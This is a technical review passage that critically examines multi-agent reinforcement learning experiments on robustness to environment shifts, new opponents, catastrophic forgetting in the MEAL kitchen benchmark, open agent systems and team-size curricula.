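Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of the radius in a two-step game with four agents. Each agent chooses a safe or a risky action. If a fraction f of the agents choose the risky action, the team falls into a trap with probability (0.6 + σ)f, where σ is the size of the shift. If the team avoids the trap, its expected reward grows with f.

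Their learning target also uses total variation, but subtracts the radius times the gap between the best and worst next values. In the example above, this gives 7.2 − 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. The researchers trained teams with different radii in the nominal game, froze them and tested them with and without a shift of 0.4.

| Training radius | Return without a shift | Return under a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
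| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

The ordinary team lost 90% of its return, largely because of the game's design. If all four agents take the risk, the probability of the trap rises from 60% to 100%, so a team that always does this cannot earn anything under the shift. If only two agents take the risk, the probability rises from 30% to 50%. In a less extreme game, a team without robust training might lose far less.

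A radius of 0.1 produced about four fifths of the largest gain, although a set of that size doesn't contain the shift when more than one agent takes the risk. The theorem that covers environments inside the set therefore doesn't explain the improvement. More likely, a little pessimism was enough to make some agents choose the safe action. The differences between radii above 0.2 are too small to interpret.

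Robust training lowers nominal return by about 0.03, but this loss is less certain than the gain in robustness. The results come from three training runs with 50 test episodes each, and the ordinary team's nominal return has a standard deviation of 0.444. Even if all 150 episodes count as independent, the standard error of its mean is about 0.036, which is larger than the loss. However, a separate comparison with 200 test episodes per run also found a lower nominal return with robust training. The ordinary team's return fell from 0.392 to 0.063, while the return of a team with a training radius of 0.3 fell from 0.338 to 0.277.

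In that comparison, the two curves crossed at a shift of about 0.1, so an operator who expects smaller shifts would do better on average with ordinary training. Robust training also reduced the standard deviation of nominal results from 0.444 to 0.112 at a radius of 0.3.

### Heating a building in another climate

In Qu and colleagues' main experiment, which is closer to a practical task, agents control the heating and cooling of a simulated building and try to keep each of its several zones at a set temperature. An episode lasts one day, with a decision every five minutes. The researchers trained the agents in one climate and season and tested them in others.

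The table shows normalised returns averaged over five training runs. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values. QTRAN learns the team's value separately and ties the agents' values to it. "Several environments" is an earlier method that trains on a fixed set of environments and maximises the worst result among them, so it combines both countermeasures.

| Shift | Algorithm | Ordinary | Several environments | Robust, total variation | Robust, anything with probability ρ |
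|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | VDN | 0.877 | 0.624 | 0.898 | 0.869 |
| Season | QMIX | 0.895 | 0.499 | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| Season | QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.508 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| Climate and season | VDN | 0.440 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.551 |
| Climate and season | QMIX | 0.478 | 0.383 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Climate and season | QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.520 | 0.733 | 0.682 |

The total variation version beat ordinary training in all six rows, but most of the differences are modest. The largest, for VDN under the combined shift, is 0.187, or about three standard errors. For QMIX under the same shift, the gain of 0.042 is smaller than the standard error of either average. The study reports improvements of 10–40% under the combined shift. The total variation version gained 9% to 43%, but the other version gained only 4% to 5% with QMIX and QTRAN.

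The earlier method shows a weakness of preparing for the worst of a few known environments. Its scores barely changed with the severity of the climate shift, but they were low in most conditions. Such consistency is of little use to an operator if a less consistent team performs better in every climate that matters. Under the combined shift, however, the earlier method with VDN did as well as the best robust version.

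The robust teams also had an advantage because the researchers chose the radius by testing candidates in two environments that differed from the training one. An operator would need at least one such environment, real or simulated, to choose a radius this way.

### When robust training raises the nominal score

Qu and colleagues report that robust training sometimes also improved results in the training environment, which seems to contradict the small loss in the risk game. Nominal scores come from tests without any shift, so the difference must come from the task or the learning, not from the kind of shift used in the tests.

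If robust training raises the score under nominal conditions, ordinary training must have stopped short of the best policy for those conditions. This could easily happen in the building, where a day has 288 decisions and each agent acts on limited information. The risk game has one decision per agent and 16 joint actions, so ordinary training can come close to the best policy.

The benefit may come from a lower effective discount factor. The target r + γ(1 − ρ)Q′ gives less weight to Q′, which is itself an estimate, so less of its error carries over from one step to the next. Qu and colleagues instead suggest that robust training reduces errors that arise from partial observation and decentralised execution. To separate the two explanations, one could compare robust training with ordinary training whose discount factor has been tuned as carefully as the radius. If both did equally well, the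 benefit would have little to do with preparing for new conditions.

The tasks also differ in how much performance a cautious policy gives up. In the risk game, the action that earns more leads to the trap, so a careful team must give up reward. In a building, a policy that keeps temperatures steady without relying on a particular weather pattern may be good in any climate. The performance lost to robustness is therefore likely to depend on the task, and neither result gives a general estimate of it. The evidence for a nominal gain is also weak, since it comes from several cases averaged over only five runs, and the nominal loss in the risk game is within the noise.

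### When the radius is too large

A second experiment by Qu and colleagues disturbs the sensors. Three stalkers fight five zealots in StarCraft, and during testing each agent receives a wrong position for every enemy. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.75 in normalised units. If the positions are scaled by the sight radius of 9, the standard deviation is almost 7, more than the shooting range of 6.

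Small values of ρ significantly raised the win rate under this noise. As ρ increased further, the gain shrank and performance deteriorated, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. They used only the rule with the target r + γ(1 − ρ)Q′, which shortens the planning horizon as ρ grows. At ρ = 0.1, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 0.5% of its usual weight, so the team can't plan a long retreat.

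This also explains why a large radius did no visible harm in the risk game. The pessimism in that game applies only once, between the choice and its result, so it cannot build up. A radius that is safe in a short task may be far too large in a long one.

The researchers consider the rise and fall consistent with their theory, but the theory's guarantee doesn't apply to this test. A set with radius ρ contains only models in which the nominal outcome distribution still applies with probability at least 1 − ρ. Noise on every enemy's position practically never leaves an observation unchanged, so the test lies outside the set for every ρ below 1. The improvement is an empirical result for one battle and one kind of noise.

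### Opponents that follow a new script

A new opponent changes the dynamics an agent faces, just as a new partner does. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) kept the armies and the reward fixed and varied only the script that controls the enemy and the starting distance between the teams. They used five battles, such as five marines against six, in SMAX, the simplified version of the StarCraft benchmark.

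A script determines whether the enemy shoots, whom it attacks (the closest, the weakest or a random unit), whether it is persistent, where it moves and whom it targets. An enemy that shoots has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible scripts, and one that doesn't has 9. With three starting distances, the 63 scripts give 189 configurations. The scripts react to the agents' positions but don't learn.

MAPPO and QMIX teams trained only against the default script won almost every battle against it but far fewer against modified scripts. In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues therefore trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and tested them on 3, 5 or 10 others. They compared MAPPO, QMIX, a version of MAPPO that infers a code for the current configuration from each agent's history, and M3PPO, which trains MAPPO against a worst case.

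Their own method, LEICA, gives agents an extra reward for actions that may influence how the enemy behaves later. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the state into quantities that the team's actions change immediately (its own positions, the enemy's health) and quantities that mostly depend on the enemy (the enemy's positions, the team's own health). To find the split automatically, a network predicts the next state, and the software checks which predictions change when it swaps one agent's action for another.
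2. Each agent condenses its history into two codes. One helps to predict the immediate quantities from the state and the agent's action. The other helps to predict the enemy's response without using the action.
3. Each immediate quantity j gets a weight wⱼ. Early in training, the weight depends mainly on how strongly j affects the predicted response of the enemy one step later. Later it depends mainly on how strongly j affects the critic's estimate of the team's return.
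4. The agent's extra reward is 0.03 × Σ wⱼΔⱼ, where Δⱼ is the predicted change in j under the chosen action, minus the average predicted change under the agent's current policy.

Suppose an agent's move shifts its position by 2, its policy would shift it by 0.5 on average, and the weight is 0.4. The extra reward is then 0.03 × 0.4 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.018. The predictors of steps 2 to 4 are needed only in training. The agent adapts at execution by using its history during a battle to recognise the opponent.

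The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the five battles and eight training runs per battle. The first number in each cell is for configurations used in training, and the second is for new ones.

| Method | 3 training configurations | 10 training configurations | 30 training configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 |
| MAPPO with inferred code | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 |
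| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 |
| M3PPO (worst case) | 42.1 / 34.5 | 31.7 / 1.8 | 46.5 / 9.5 |
| LEICA | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 |

LEICA won more often than the other methods throughout. Averaged over all three training sizes, its win rate on new configurations was 25 percentage points higher than MAPPO's (95% confidence interval 15 to 35). Much of this advantage comes from the extra reward. With 10 training configurations, a version that infers the codes but gives no extra reward won only 28.1% of battles against new opponents. LEICA's win rate still fell between familiar and new configurations, by 21 points with 10 training configurations and by 30 points with 30.

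MAPPO's win rate on new configurations fell from 66.5% to 17.2% as the number of training configurations grew, but the three columns use different test opponents, so the drop does not show that training on more configurations made teams less robust. In the smallest experiment, every configuration has a starting distance of 0.6 (on a scale from 0.4 to 0.8), and two of the three new configurations differ from a training configuration in only one setting. The larger experiments also vary the distance. Measuring the benefit of variety would require testing all the teams on the same opponents.

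The lists of configurations also suggest that the new opponents in the two larger experiments are simply harder to beat. All of them shoot, whereas the enemies in 1 of the 10 medium training configurations and 5 of the 30 large ones do not. Enemies move at random in 3 of the 10 medium training configurations and none of the 5 test configurations. In the large experiment, they do so in 11 of the 30 training configurations and 1 of the 10 test configurations.

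Non-shooting enemies alone can't explain the gap. Even if MAPPO beat all of them, it would still have to win about 49% of the time against the other nine medium training configurations to average 53.7%. It won only 19.7% against new configurations. How much the other differences contribute is unclear, because the study doesn't include teams trained on the test configurations.

M3PPO, which trains for the worst case, did worse here than ordinary training with MAPPO, even against familiar opponents. The likely reason is that its worst case consists of altered actions, which need not resemble an enemy that follows a different plan. M3PPO also has a different kind of critic from MAPPO, so the worst-case objective may not be the only cause. The comparison leaves out robust value factorisation, which might have done better.

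### Actions that fail

In a further test, Kim and colleagues replaced each of the team's own actions with a random valid one with probability p, as if the controls were faulty. The table gives win rates in per cent for the medium experiment.

| p | LEICA, familiar opponents | LEICA, new opponents | MAPPO, familiar opponents | MAPPO, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 19.7 |
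| 0.1 | 60.4 | 32.0 | 52.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 39.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 |

Faults and new opponents together do more harm than their separate effects suggest. With familiar opponents, faults at p = 0.2 left LEICA with about two thirds of its win rate. If the same fraction applied to new opponents, it would win 36% of those battles, but it won 12%. Testing one disturbance at a time can therefore make a team look safer than it is when disturbances occur together, such as when a wheel slips and a sensor fails on the same day in a warehouse.

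Random enemy actions had a less consistent effect. When 10% of the enemy's actions were random, MAPPO's win rate against familiar scripts dropped from 53.7% to 27.8%. At 40%, it reached 95.6% against familiar scripts and 93.1% against new ones. Kim and colleagues point out that random actions weaken the enemy, which explains the rise but not the initial drop. Testing only at 0% and 40%, for example, would miss the drop.

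### Late messages and agents at different speeds

The agents in these three studies exchange no messages during execution, and all of them choose an action at every step. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much a bad radio link or a slow member would reduce a team's performance. A simple calculation shows which tests would be informative.

If a robot broadcasts its position at every step and each message is lost independently with probability p, the newest message received is on average p/(1 − p) steps old. This is 0.11 steps at a loss rate of 10% and 1 step at 50%. A constant delay of three steps makes the information as old, on average, as losing 75% of the messages. With that delay, a robot that moves one cell per step can be three cells away from its reported position, which is enough to cause a collision in a narrow aisle.

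Radio failures in a building also tend to come in runs, for example when a robot drives behind a metal rack. If 20 messages in a row are lost, its teammates are left with information up to 20 steps old, even if the average loss rate over the day is only 5%. Independent losses at that rate would almost never produce such a gap. A team that seems robust in experiments with independent losses may therefore fail when a robot first enters a dead zone.

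Agents that act at different speeds create a related problem. If one of four robots chooses a new action only every third step, its action can depend on observations up to two steps old, and its teammates face a partner that reacts later than the one they trained with. The slow robot also does less work. If output is proportional to the number of decisions, the team has the capacity of 3⅓ robots instead of 4, and deliveries would fall by 17% even with perfect coordination. Only a larger loss would indicate that the frozen policies cope badly with the difference in speed.

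## Experiments in which learning continues while tasks, teams or partners change

Each robot in a learning team faces a changing environment even when an operator changes nothing, because its teammates are learning too. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. For example, two robots might repeatedly choose between two aisles, earning 1 if they pick different aisles and 0 if they block each other. While robot 2 goes left 20% of the time, robot 1 earns an average of 0.8 by going left and 0.2 by going right. If robot 2 learns to go left 80% of the time, robot 1 earns 0.2 by going left and 0.8 by going right. The floor and the reward rule have not changed, but robot 1's past experience now favours the wrong aisle.

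When both robots learn at once, each can adapt to behaviour that the other is also changing. If they collide on the left, each learns that the right is better, and they collide there too. Small updates make this less likely, so PPO's limit on the size of an update may help. *HAPPO*, a variant of MAPPO, instead updates the agents one after another within each round of training. In the regret bounds for drifting payoffs, changes in the partners' policies count towards the total change.

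This kind of change usually fades as the policies settle. If the operator also changes the floor, the team or the partners, the agents have to learn new skills without losing their old ones. Researchers call a severe loss of old skills *catastrophic forgetting*, and methods that try to prevent it are part of *continual learning*.

### A long series of kitchens

The largest experiments on this problem are in *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates Overcooked kitchens automatically. Two cooks train in one kitchen for 100 million steps, then move to the next and never train in the old one again. Easy kitchens are 6 or 7 cells wide and long, with obstacles on about 15% of the cells. Hard ones are 10 or 11 cells wide and long, with obstacles on 35% of the cells, and walls often separate the cooks so that neither can make soup alone. A sequence of 100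 kitchens takes about four hours on one graphics processor.

The score is the number of soups delivered, divided by an estimate of what one perfect cook could deliver. The estimate assumes that each soup takes 18 steps for handling items and 20 for cooking, plus walking time. With 22 steps of walking, a soup takes 60 steps, so one cook could deliver 6 in 400 steps. Two cooks who deliver 9 score 1.5. A single cook can beat the estimate by fetching a plate while the soup cooks, and in one experiment single cooks averaged 1.03.

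To measure forgetting in one kitchen, let s* be the team's score when training there ends, at time τ, and s(t) its score at a later time t. The relative drop is

d(t) = max(0, (s* − s(t)) / s*).

Forgetting is the weighted average of d(t) from τ to the end of the sequence, T, with weights exp(−λ(t − τ)/(T − τ)). Suppose a team scores 1.5 at first, then 1.2, 0.75 and 0.75 in three evenly spaced later tests. As fractions of the first score, the drops are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. For λ = 1, the weights are 0.72, 0.51 and 0.37, and forgetting is 0.37. If the drops came in the order 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, forgetting would be 0.43, because early losses count more. The benchmark averages forgetting over all kitchens except the last.

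Fine-tuning has no protection against forgetting. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered in earlier kitchens:

(λ/2) · Σₜ Σᵢ Fₜᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₜᵢ)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θ*ₜᵢ is its value after training in kitchen t. Fₜᵢ, the *Fisher information*, estimates how much a small change in the parameter would alter the policy's actions in that kitchen. If one parameter has F = 4 and another has F = 0.01, moving each by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty for the first and 0.00125 for the second (with λ = 1). Training in a new kitchen therefore mostly changes parameters that have little effect on the policy's actions in the old ones. *Online EWC* keeps a single running total of F, multiplies it by 0.9 before adding the values from each new kitchen, and measures changes only from the parameter values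 after the most recent kitchen.

*PackNet* divides the network among kitchens. After training on each one, it permanently freezes the most important weights and releases the rest for later kitchens. An earlier kitchen's policy can't deteriorate as long as the software can identify the current kitchen and activate the right weights. But the free capacity eventually runs out. An equal split gives each kitchen 5% of the network when there are 20 kitchens and 1% when there are 100.

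The table shows results for IPPO on sequences of 20 kitchens. Each cell gives the final score averaged over all kitchens, then forgetting, then *forward transfer*, which compares learning in a new kitchen with learning by a team that starts from scratch. *Online MAS* resembles Online EWC but measures a parameter's importance by its effect on the network's output. *AGEM* stores old experience and removes the part of each update that conflicts with it.

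| Method | Easy kitchens | Medium kitchens | Hard kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 / 0.70 / −0.32 | 0.05 / 0.72 / −0.36 | 0.01 / 0.59 / −0.59 |
| EWC | 1.00 / 0.02 / −0.58 | 0.98 / 0.03 / −0.61 | 0.62 / 0.01 / −0.71 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 / 0.00 / −0.21 | 1.34 / 0.01 / −0.30 | 1.13 / 0.02 / −0.39 |
| Online MAS | 1.63 / 0.03 / −0.15 | 0.76 / 0.22 / −0.08 | 0.53 / 0.29 / −0.16 |
| AGEM | 1.17 / 0.41 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.41 / −0.08 |
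| PackNet | 1.75 / 0.00 / −0.05 | 1.38 / 0.00 / −0.21 | 1.29 / 0.00 / −0.33 |

A team would get a final score of 0.05 over 20 kitchens by scoring 1 in the last kitchen and 0 in the other 19. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the cooks able to work in little more than the last kitchen they trained in. Online EWC and PackNet prevent almost all of this forgetting.

A method that does well in easy kitchens can do poorly in hard ones. Online MAS scores second best in easy kitchens, but in hard ones it scores lower than every other method Tomilin and colleagues tried except fine-tuning. Its forgetting rises from 0.03 to 0.29, while Online EWC's stays near zero.

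### Does protecting old skills slow down new ones?

Most of the transfer values are negative, so experienced teams learned more slowly than new ones. Tomilin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and the ability to learn. The results for EWC and Online EWC fit that explanation, since the one with the stricter penalty has lower transfer. But fine-tuning does nothing to protect earlier learning, and its transfer in easy kitchens is still −0.32, worse than that of Online EWC or PackNet, so protection can't be the only cause.

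Long training may itself make a network less able to learn. When the researchers fine-tuned a network on the same ten kitchens ten times over, its learning performance in the repetitions averaged 20% below the first pass. The share of nearly inactive units was 51%, compared with 41% after a single pass.

The transfer values are also less reliable than the other two measures. If A is the experienced team's average score during training and B is the new team's, transfer is (A − B)/(1 − B). This works for win rates, which can't exceed 1, but scores in these kitchens can exceed 1. With A = 1.0 and B = 1.2, the formula gives +1 although the experienced team did worse. In the published training curves, teams trained with PackNet deliver more soups than new teams in easy kitchens, yet PackNet's transfer there is −0.05. In two smaller comparisons in the same study, plain EWC in easy kitchens has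 a transfer of +0.20 instead of −0.58, a difference the study doesn't explain.

The learning algorithm also affects the score. In easy kitchens, replacing IPPO with HAPPO, which updates agents in turn, raised the score from 1.00 to 1.47 for EWC and from 1.61 to 1.80 for Online EWC. MAPPO, which updates all agents at once, gave 1.08 and 1.57. Updating agents in turn therefore seems to help these two methods, perhaps because it reduces the disturbance from teammates learning at the same time. PackNet didn't benefit, scoring 1.63 with HAPPO and 1.75 with IPPO.

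### What longer sequences reveal

Experiments that change the number of kitchens provide the strongest evidence that protection can block new learning. The table combines three experiments on easy kitchens. The total is the average score multiplied by the number of kitchens.

| Kitchens | EWC: average | EWC: total | Online EWC: average | Online EWC: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 16 | 1.55 | 15.5 |
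| 20 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.61 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23 | 1.45 | 145 |

EWC and Online EWC perform about equally well with ten kitchens, but with 100, Online EWC scores more than six times as high. EWC's total hardly grows after the first ten kitchens, so the team has almost stopped learning.

The penalty formula explains why. Suppose every kitchen gives a parameter the same importance F. When training starts in the tenth kitchen, plain EWC holds the parameter with a strength of 9F, and Online EWC with 6.1F. By the hundredth, the strength has reached 99F under plain EWC but stays below 10F under Online EWC, because earlier kitchens' contributions fade. A smaller λ might have kept plain EWC flexible for longer but caused more forgetting early on. The researchers list a single value of λ for each method, so the result doesn't rule this out.

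Methods that have succeeded only on short sequences may therefore fail on long ones. This includes PackNet, because the 100-kitchen comparison tested only the two versions of EWC.

### More cooks and changing partners

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the number of cooks, using IPPO with Online EWC. The cells give the final score and forgetting.

| Cooks | Easy kitchens | Medium kitchens |
|---|---|---|
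| 1 | 1.03 / 0.18 | 0.97 / 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 / 0.03 | 1.34 / 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.49 / 0.21 | 1.43 / 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.27 / 0.19 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.96 / 0.27 | 1.03 / 0.69 |

They conclude that continual learning becomes harder with every added agent. The jump in forgetting from 0.10 to 0.82 in medium kitchens supports this, but a single cook forgets more than two cooks do, and five cooks in a medium kitchen forget less than four do. The lower scores of large teams may reflect crowding, because five cooks in a small kitchen get in each other's way even if they remember everything. Results from other environments are also mixed. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, forgetting stayed at 0.04 to 0.05 between three and eight agents. In SMAX, it rose from 1.33 to 1.71 between five and eight agents, but the formula for forgetting can't give a value above 1 when scores are never negative,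 so those numbers must be on a different scale or contain an error.

In a separate experiment, the kitchen stayed the same and the partner changed. One cook learned to work with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. Three were trained policies chosen to be incompatible with one another, one was a planner that imitates human play, and the others followed narrow rules such as carrying only onions or standing still. The partners themselves did not learn. In the *Coordination Ring* layout, fine-tuning, Online EWC and Online MAS all learned to work with each new partner about equally well. But with fine-tuning, the score with the old partner collapsed almost as soon as the next one arrived, while the other two methods kept much of it. All runs used the same order of partners, so the experiment did not test how much the results depend on that order.

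*Lifelong Hanabi* (2021) used the cooperative card game Hanabi to test how agents that keep learning coordinate with unfamiliar teammates.

A team can also keep its score while its division of labour changes. To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues calculated how much the cooks' action frequencies differ from each other and applied the forgetting formula to that difference instead of the score. For Online EWC in easy kitchens, forgetting was 0.28 by this measure and 0.06 by score. They interpret the gap as a loss of coordination. However, the measure is a poor guide to coordination, because two cooks who deliver nothing can still behave very differently from each other. For fine-tuning in easy kitchens, it shows no forgetting even though the score had collapsed. The Online EWC result does suggest that roles shifted, which could matter if a stranger later replaces one of the cooks.

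### What the benchmark leaves out

In the main experiments, both cooks see the whole kitchen, the software signals every change, and the network has a separate output layer for each kitchen. Replacing these layers with a shared one cut the scores of EWC, MAS and ER-ACE (another method that stores old experience) to about a third. A warehouse robot that has to detect floor plan changes by itself would lack the information to choose an output layer. The reported retention is therefore closer to a best case.

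Restricting each cook's view to a few nearby cells lowered scores, but a network designed for images recovered most of the loss. The researchers also changed the kitchen's rules between tasks, varying recipes and cooking times and adding slippery floors and actions that sometimes repeat. With all four changes together, Online EWC's score fell by 30% in easy kitchens and 41% in hard ones. Slippery floors make some of that drop unavoidable. The job in all of these tests is still to cook and deliver onion soup, so the results are weak evidence of how well a team would learn a different kind of work.

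### Remembering relations instead of positions

The kitchen experiments keep the number of cooks fixed throughout a sequence. In *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained StarCraft teams on a sequence of battles of different sizes: five marines against six, twelve against twelve, five against five, and eight against nine. In their method, RPG, an attention network summarises how an agent relates to its teammates and enemies, whatever their number. A hypernetwork then generates a separate decision layer for each battle from a learned code for that battle.

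The attention network and the hypernetwork each have a penalty against forgetting. In the attention network, a parameter's importance is (g · θ)², where g is the gradient of the loss and θ is the parameter's value. This approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were set to zero. The penalty is weaker if the team does badly in its first attempts at a new battle, so that it can learn more freely when its existing behavior doesn't work. The hypernetwork's penalty applies to changes in the decision layers it generates for old battles.

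At the end of training in each of the four battles, RPG teams won 87.5%, 100%, 100% and 91% of games. Replacing the hypernetwork with an ordinary shared decision layer lowered the win rate in the last battle to 59%. Without the penalty on the attention network, teams won slightly more games in the last battle (95%), but their results in the first dropped quickly once training on the second began. RPG also learned the last battle faster than *MACPro*, a method from 2024 that adds output layers as new tasks arrive.

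Yao and colleagues then tested the teams in five new battles without further training. With ten marines against eleven, RPG won 90.3% of games, compared with 89.8% for EWC and 63.1% for MAS. With fifteen marines on each side, RPG won 96.3%, compared with 73.2% for EWC and 76.9% for MAS. In the smallest battle, three against three, MAS won 91.6% and RPG won 86.5%.

The RPG paper concludes that applying continual-learning methods directly to multi-agent problems is not feasible, because EWC and MAS lost old skills and learned new battles poorly. The kitchen results contradict this as a general claim. The paper did not test Online EWC or PackNet, the two methods that did best in hard kitchens. RPG has also been tested on a sequence of only four battles. Its penalty on the attention network adds a term for every past battle, as plain EWC does, so it might stop learning in the same way after many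 more. The weaker penalty in unfamiliar battles could delay this, but only a longer sequence would show by how much.

In *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026) describe each task by a graph, such as the layout of a power grid or the target shape of a formation. The graph determines the number of agents and the dynamics or rewards. They report that forgetting also occurs in their benchmark, GRAFO, where the team varies along with the task.

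### Agents and tasks that come and go

In continual learning, each task usually lasts long enough for the team to master it. In an open agent system, agents (*agent openness*) and tasks (*task openness*) can come and go within a single run. Saleh Abadi and colleagues note in their work on PLATO that learning methods rarely handle both kinds of openness at once.

The *open Dec-POMDP*, which Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib proposed in 2017, extends the standard model to changing teams. It consists of ⟨N, 𝓘, S, A, O, φ, r, b₀, T⟩. N is the whole population of agents, and 𝓘 lists the groups that may operate together. S, A and O contain the states, actions and observations, r is the reward, b₀ the distribution over starting states and groups, and T the number of steps. The main difference lies in the dynamics,

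φ(s′, o′, I′ | a, s, I),

which gives the probability of the next state s′, the next joint observation o′ and the next group I′, given the joint action a, the state s and the current group I. A robot that leaves to recharge drops out of I. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, add task openness by including the current tasks in the state and letting them determine which actions are available. A robot that is away receives no observations, and it continues from its old history when it returns.

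Departures make it harder to work out who earned a reward, which researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. Suppose robot A fetches a shelf and puts it down near the workstation, then leaves to recharge. Robot B completes the delivery, and the team gets a reward of 1. Robot C does nothing. Before all this, the critic expected the team to earn 0.6. If the software ends A's record at its departure, the robots' results relative to this expectation are

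- A: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6
- B: 1 − 0.6 = +0.4
- C: 1 − 0.6 = +0.4

Training will make A less likely to fetch shelves and C more likely to do nothing. A is penalized because it left, whereas C would get undeserved credit from the shared reward even if no robot had left. The software could instead use the critic's estimate at the moment A left. If that estimate is 0.9 with a shelf beside the workstation, A gets 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. But the critic must then predict what the two remaining robots will achieve, which it may do badly if it has inputs for exactly three robots.

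*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* looks for such errors in a simulated wildfire with three firefighters on a 3×3 grid. The researchers trained teams for 160,000 episodes with MAPPO and with DQN, a single-agent method that learns the value of each action. Agents could drop out to refill or repair equipment, new fires could start, and equipment could wear out. Reward fell with each of these changes, and fell most when all three occurred together. The training losses also fluctuated more, and learning took about 1.2 times as long.

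The researchers attribute this to misassigned credit, but the experiment doesn't measure credit. A firefighter without suppressant can't fight fires, and new fires bring new penalties, so even a perfect team would earn less. Random arrivals also make returns harder to predict, which increases the loss even if every agent gets the right credit. A direct test would replay the same situation in the simulator with one agent's action changed, then compare the change in reward with the credit that agent received.

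One earlier finding they cite has a similar weakness. In a coverage task, removing one agent increased completion time by about 50%, and removing two nearly tripled it. If the team had three agents that shared the work perfectly, losing one would increase the time by exactly 50%, and losing two would triple it. The loss of labour could therefore explain the whole effect without any failure of coordination.

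### Training on what each agent will know

TANDEM addresses a related problem, which is that a centralised critic has access to the full state during training and so may reward behaviour that depends on facts the agents can't observe later. In the wildfire game, for instance, a firefighter can't observe how much suppressant a teammate has left, but the critic has this information.

TANDEM evaluates each action twice with the same critic, once with the full state and once with only what the agent can observe. This gives two *advantages*, A_G and A_W, which estimate how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. A gate χ then combines them:

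χ = tanh(max(−A_G · A_W, 0) / m), A = χ · A_G + (1 − χ) · A_W,

where m measures the typical spread of the product A_G · A_W. If both advantages have the same sign, χ is 0 and the policy learns from the agent's own view. If A_G = 2, A_W = −1 and m = 2, then χ is 0.76 and the combined advantage is 1.28, so the full view overrides the misleading local one.

The table shows returns in the wildfire game, averaged over 100 test episodes. COMA is an older method whose centralised critic compares each agent's action with its alternatives. "Gate closed" is TANDEM with χ fixed at 0.

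| Setting | TANDEM | Gate closed | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No openness | 48.0 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 19.7 |
| Open | 290.1 | 272.6 | 251.5 | 284.5 |
| More open | 306.6 | 309.8 | 315.3 | 290.5 |

Returns are higher in the open settings because more fires bring more points, so returns can't be compared across rows. The gate helped in one of the two open settings. In the other, closing it made no significant difference, and MAPPO had the highest average return. TANDEM also beat MAPPO in the setting without openness, where the gate never opened. TANDEM's critic processes each agent and fire separately with attention, which may explain much of that advantage.

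Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained only one policy per method and setting. Their significance tests compare two particular networks over 100 episodes, so they don't show whether TANDEM would perform better again with different random starting parameters. The results suggest that the gate may be useful in open systems, but confirming this would require several training runs per method.

### Adding agents step by step

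Designers can also change the team on purpose. A *curriculum* trains agents on easier problems before harder ones, and in MARL the easier problem is often a smaller team. *From Few to More* (2019) was an early example of this approach for large teams. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each stage doubles the team by copying every trained agent, then continues training with MADDPG. A team of 2 reaches 16 after three doublings, while adding one agent at a time would take 14 steps.

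Increasing team size in larger jumps takes fewer training stages but changes each agent's situation more. Going from four agents to eight gives each agent seven teammates instead of three, and every new agent starts with the same habits as the agent it was copied from. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) makes the transition gradual by mixing problems with the old and new team sizes and slowly increasing the share with the new size.

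In *Decentralized Coverage Path Planning with Reinforcement Learning and Dual Guidance* (2022), coverage robots start as a team of three, and another robot joins whenever the team reaches a set level of performance. The researchers avoided choosing team sizes at random because performance differs with team size. With random sizes, a running average of past results would be a poor standard for judging the latest one, and learning would be slow and unstable.

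*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses a curriculum to reduce non-stationarity. Two agents learn together, then each newcomer learns from scratch while all earlier policies stay fixed. However, the earlier agents can't adapt to the newcomer. If two robots have learned to divide the whole floor between them, a third has to work around that division, although three equal areas might be better.

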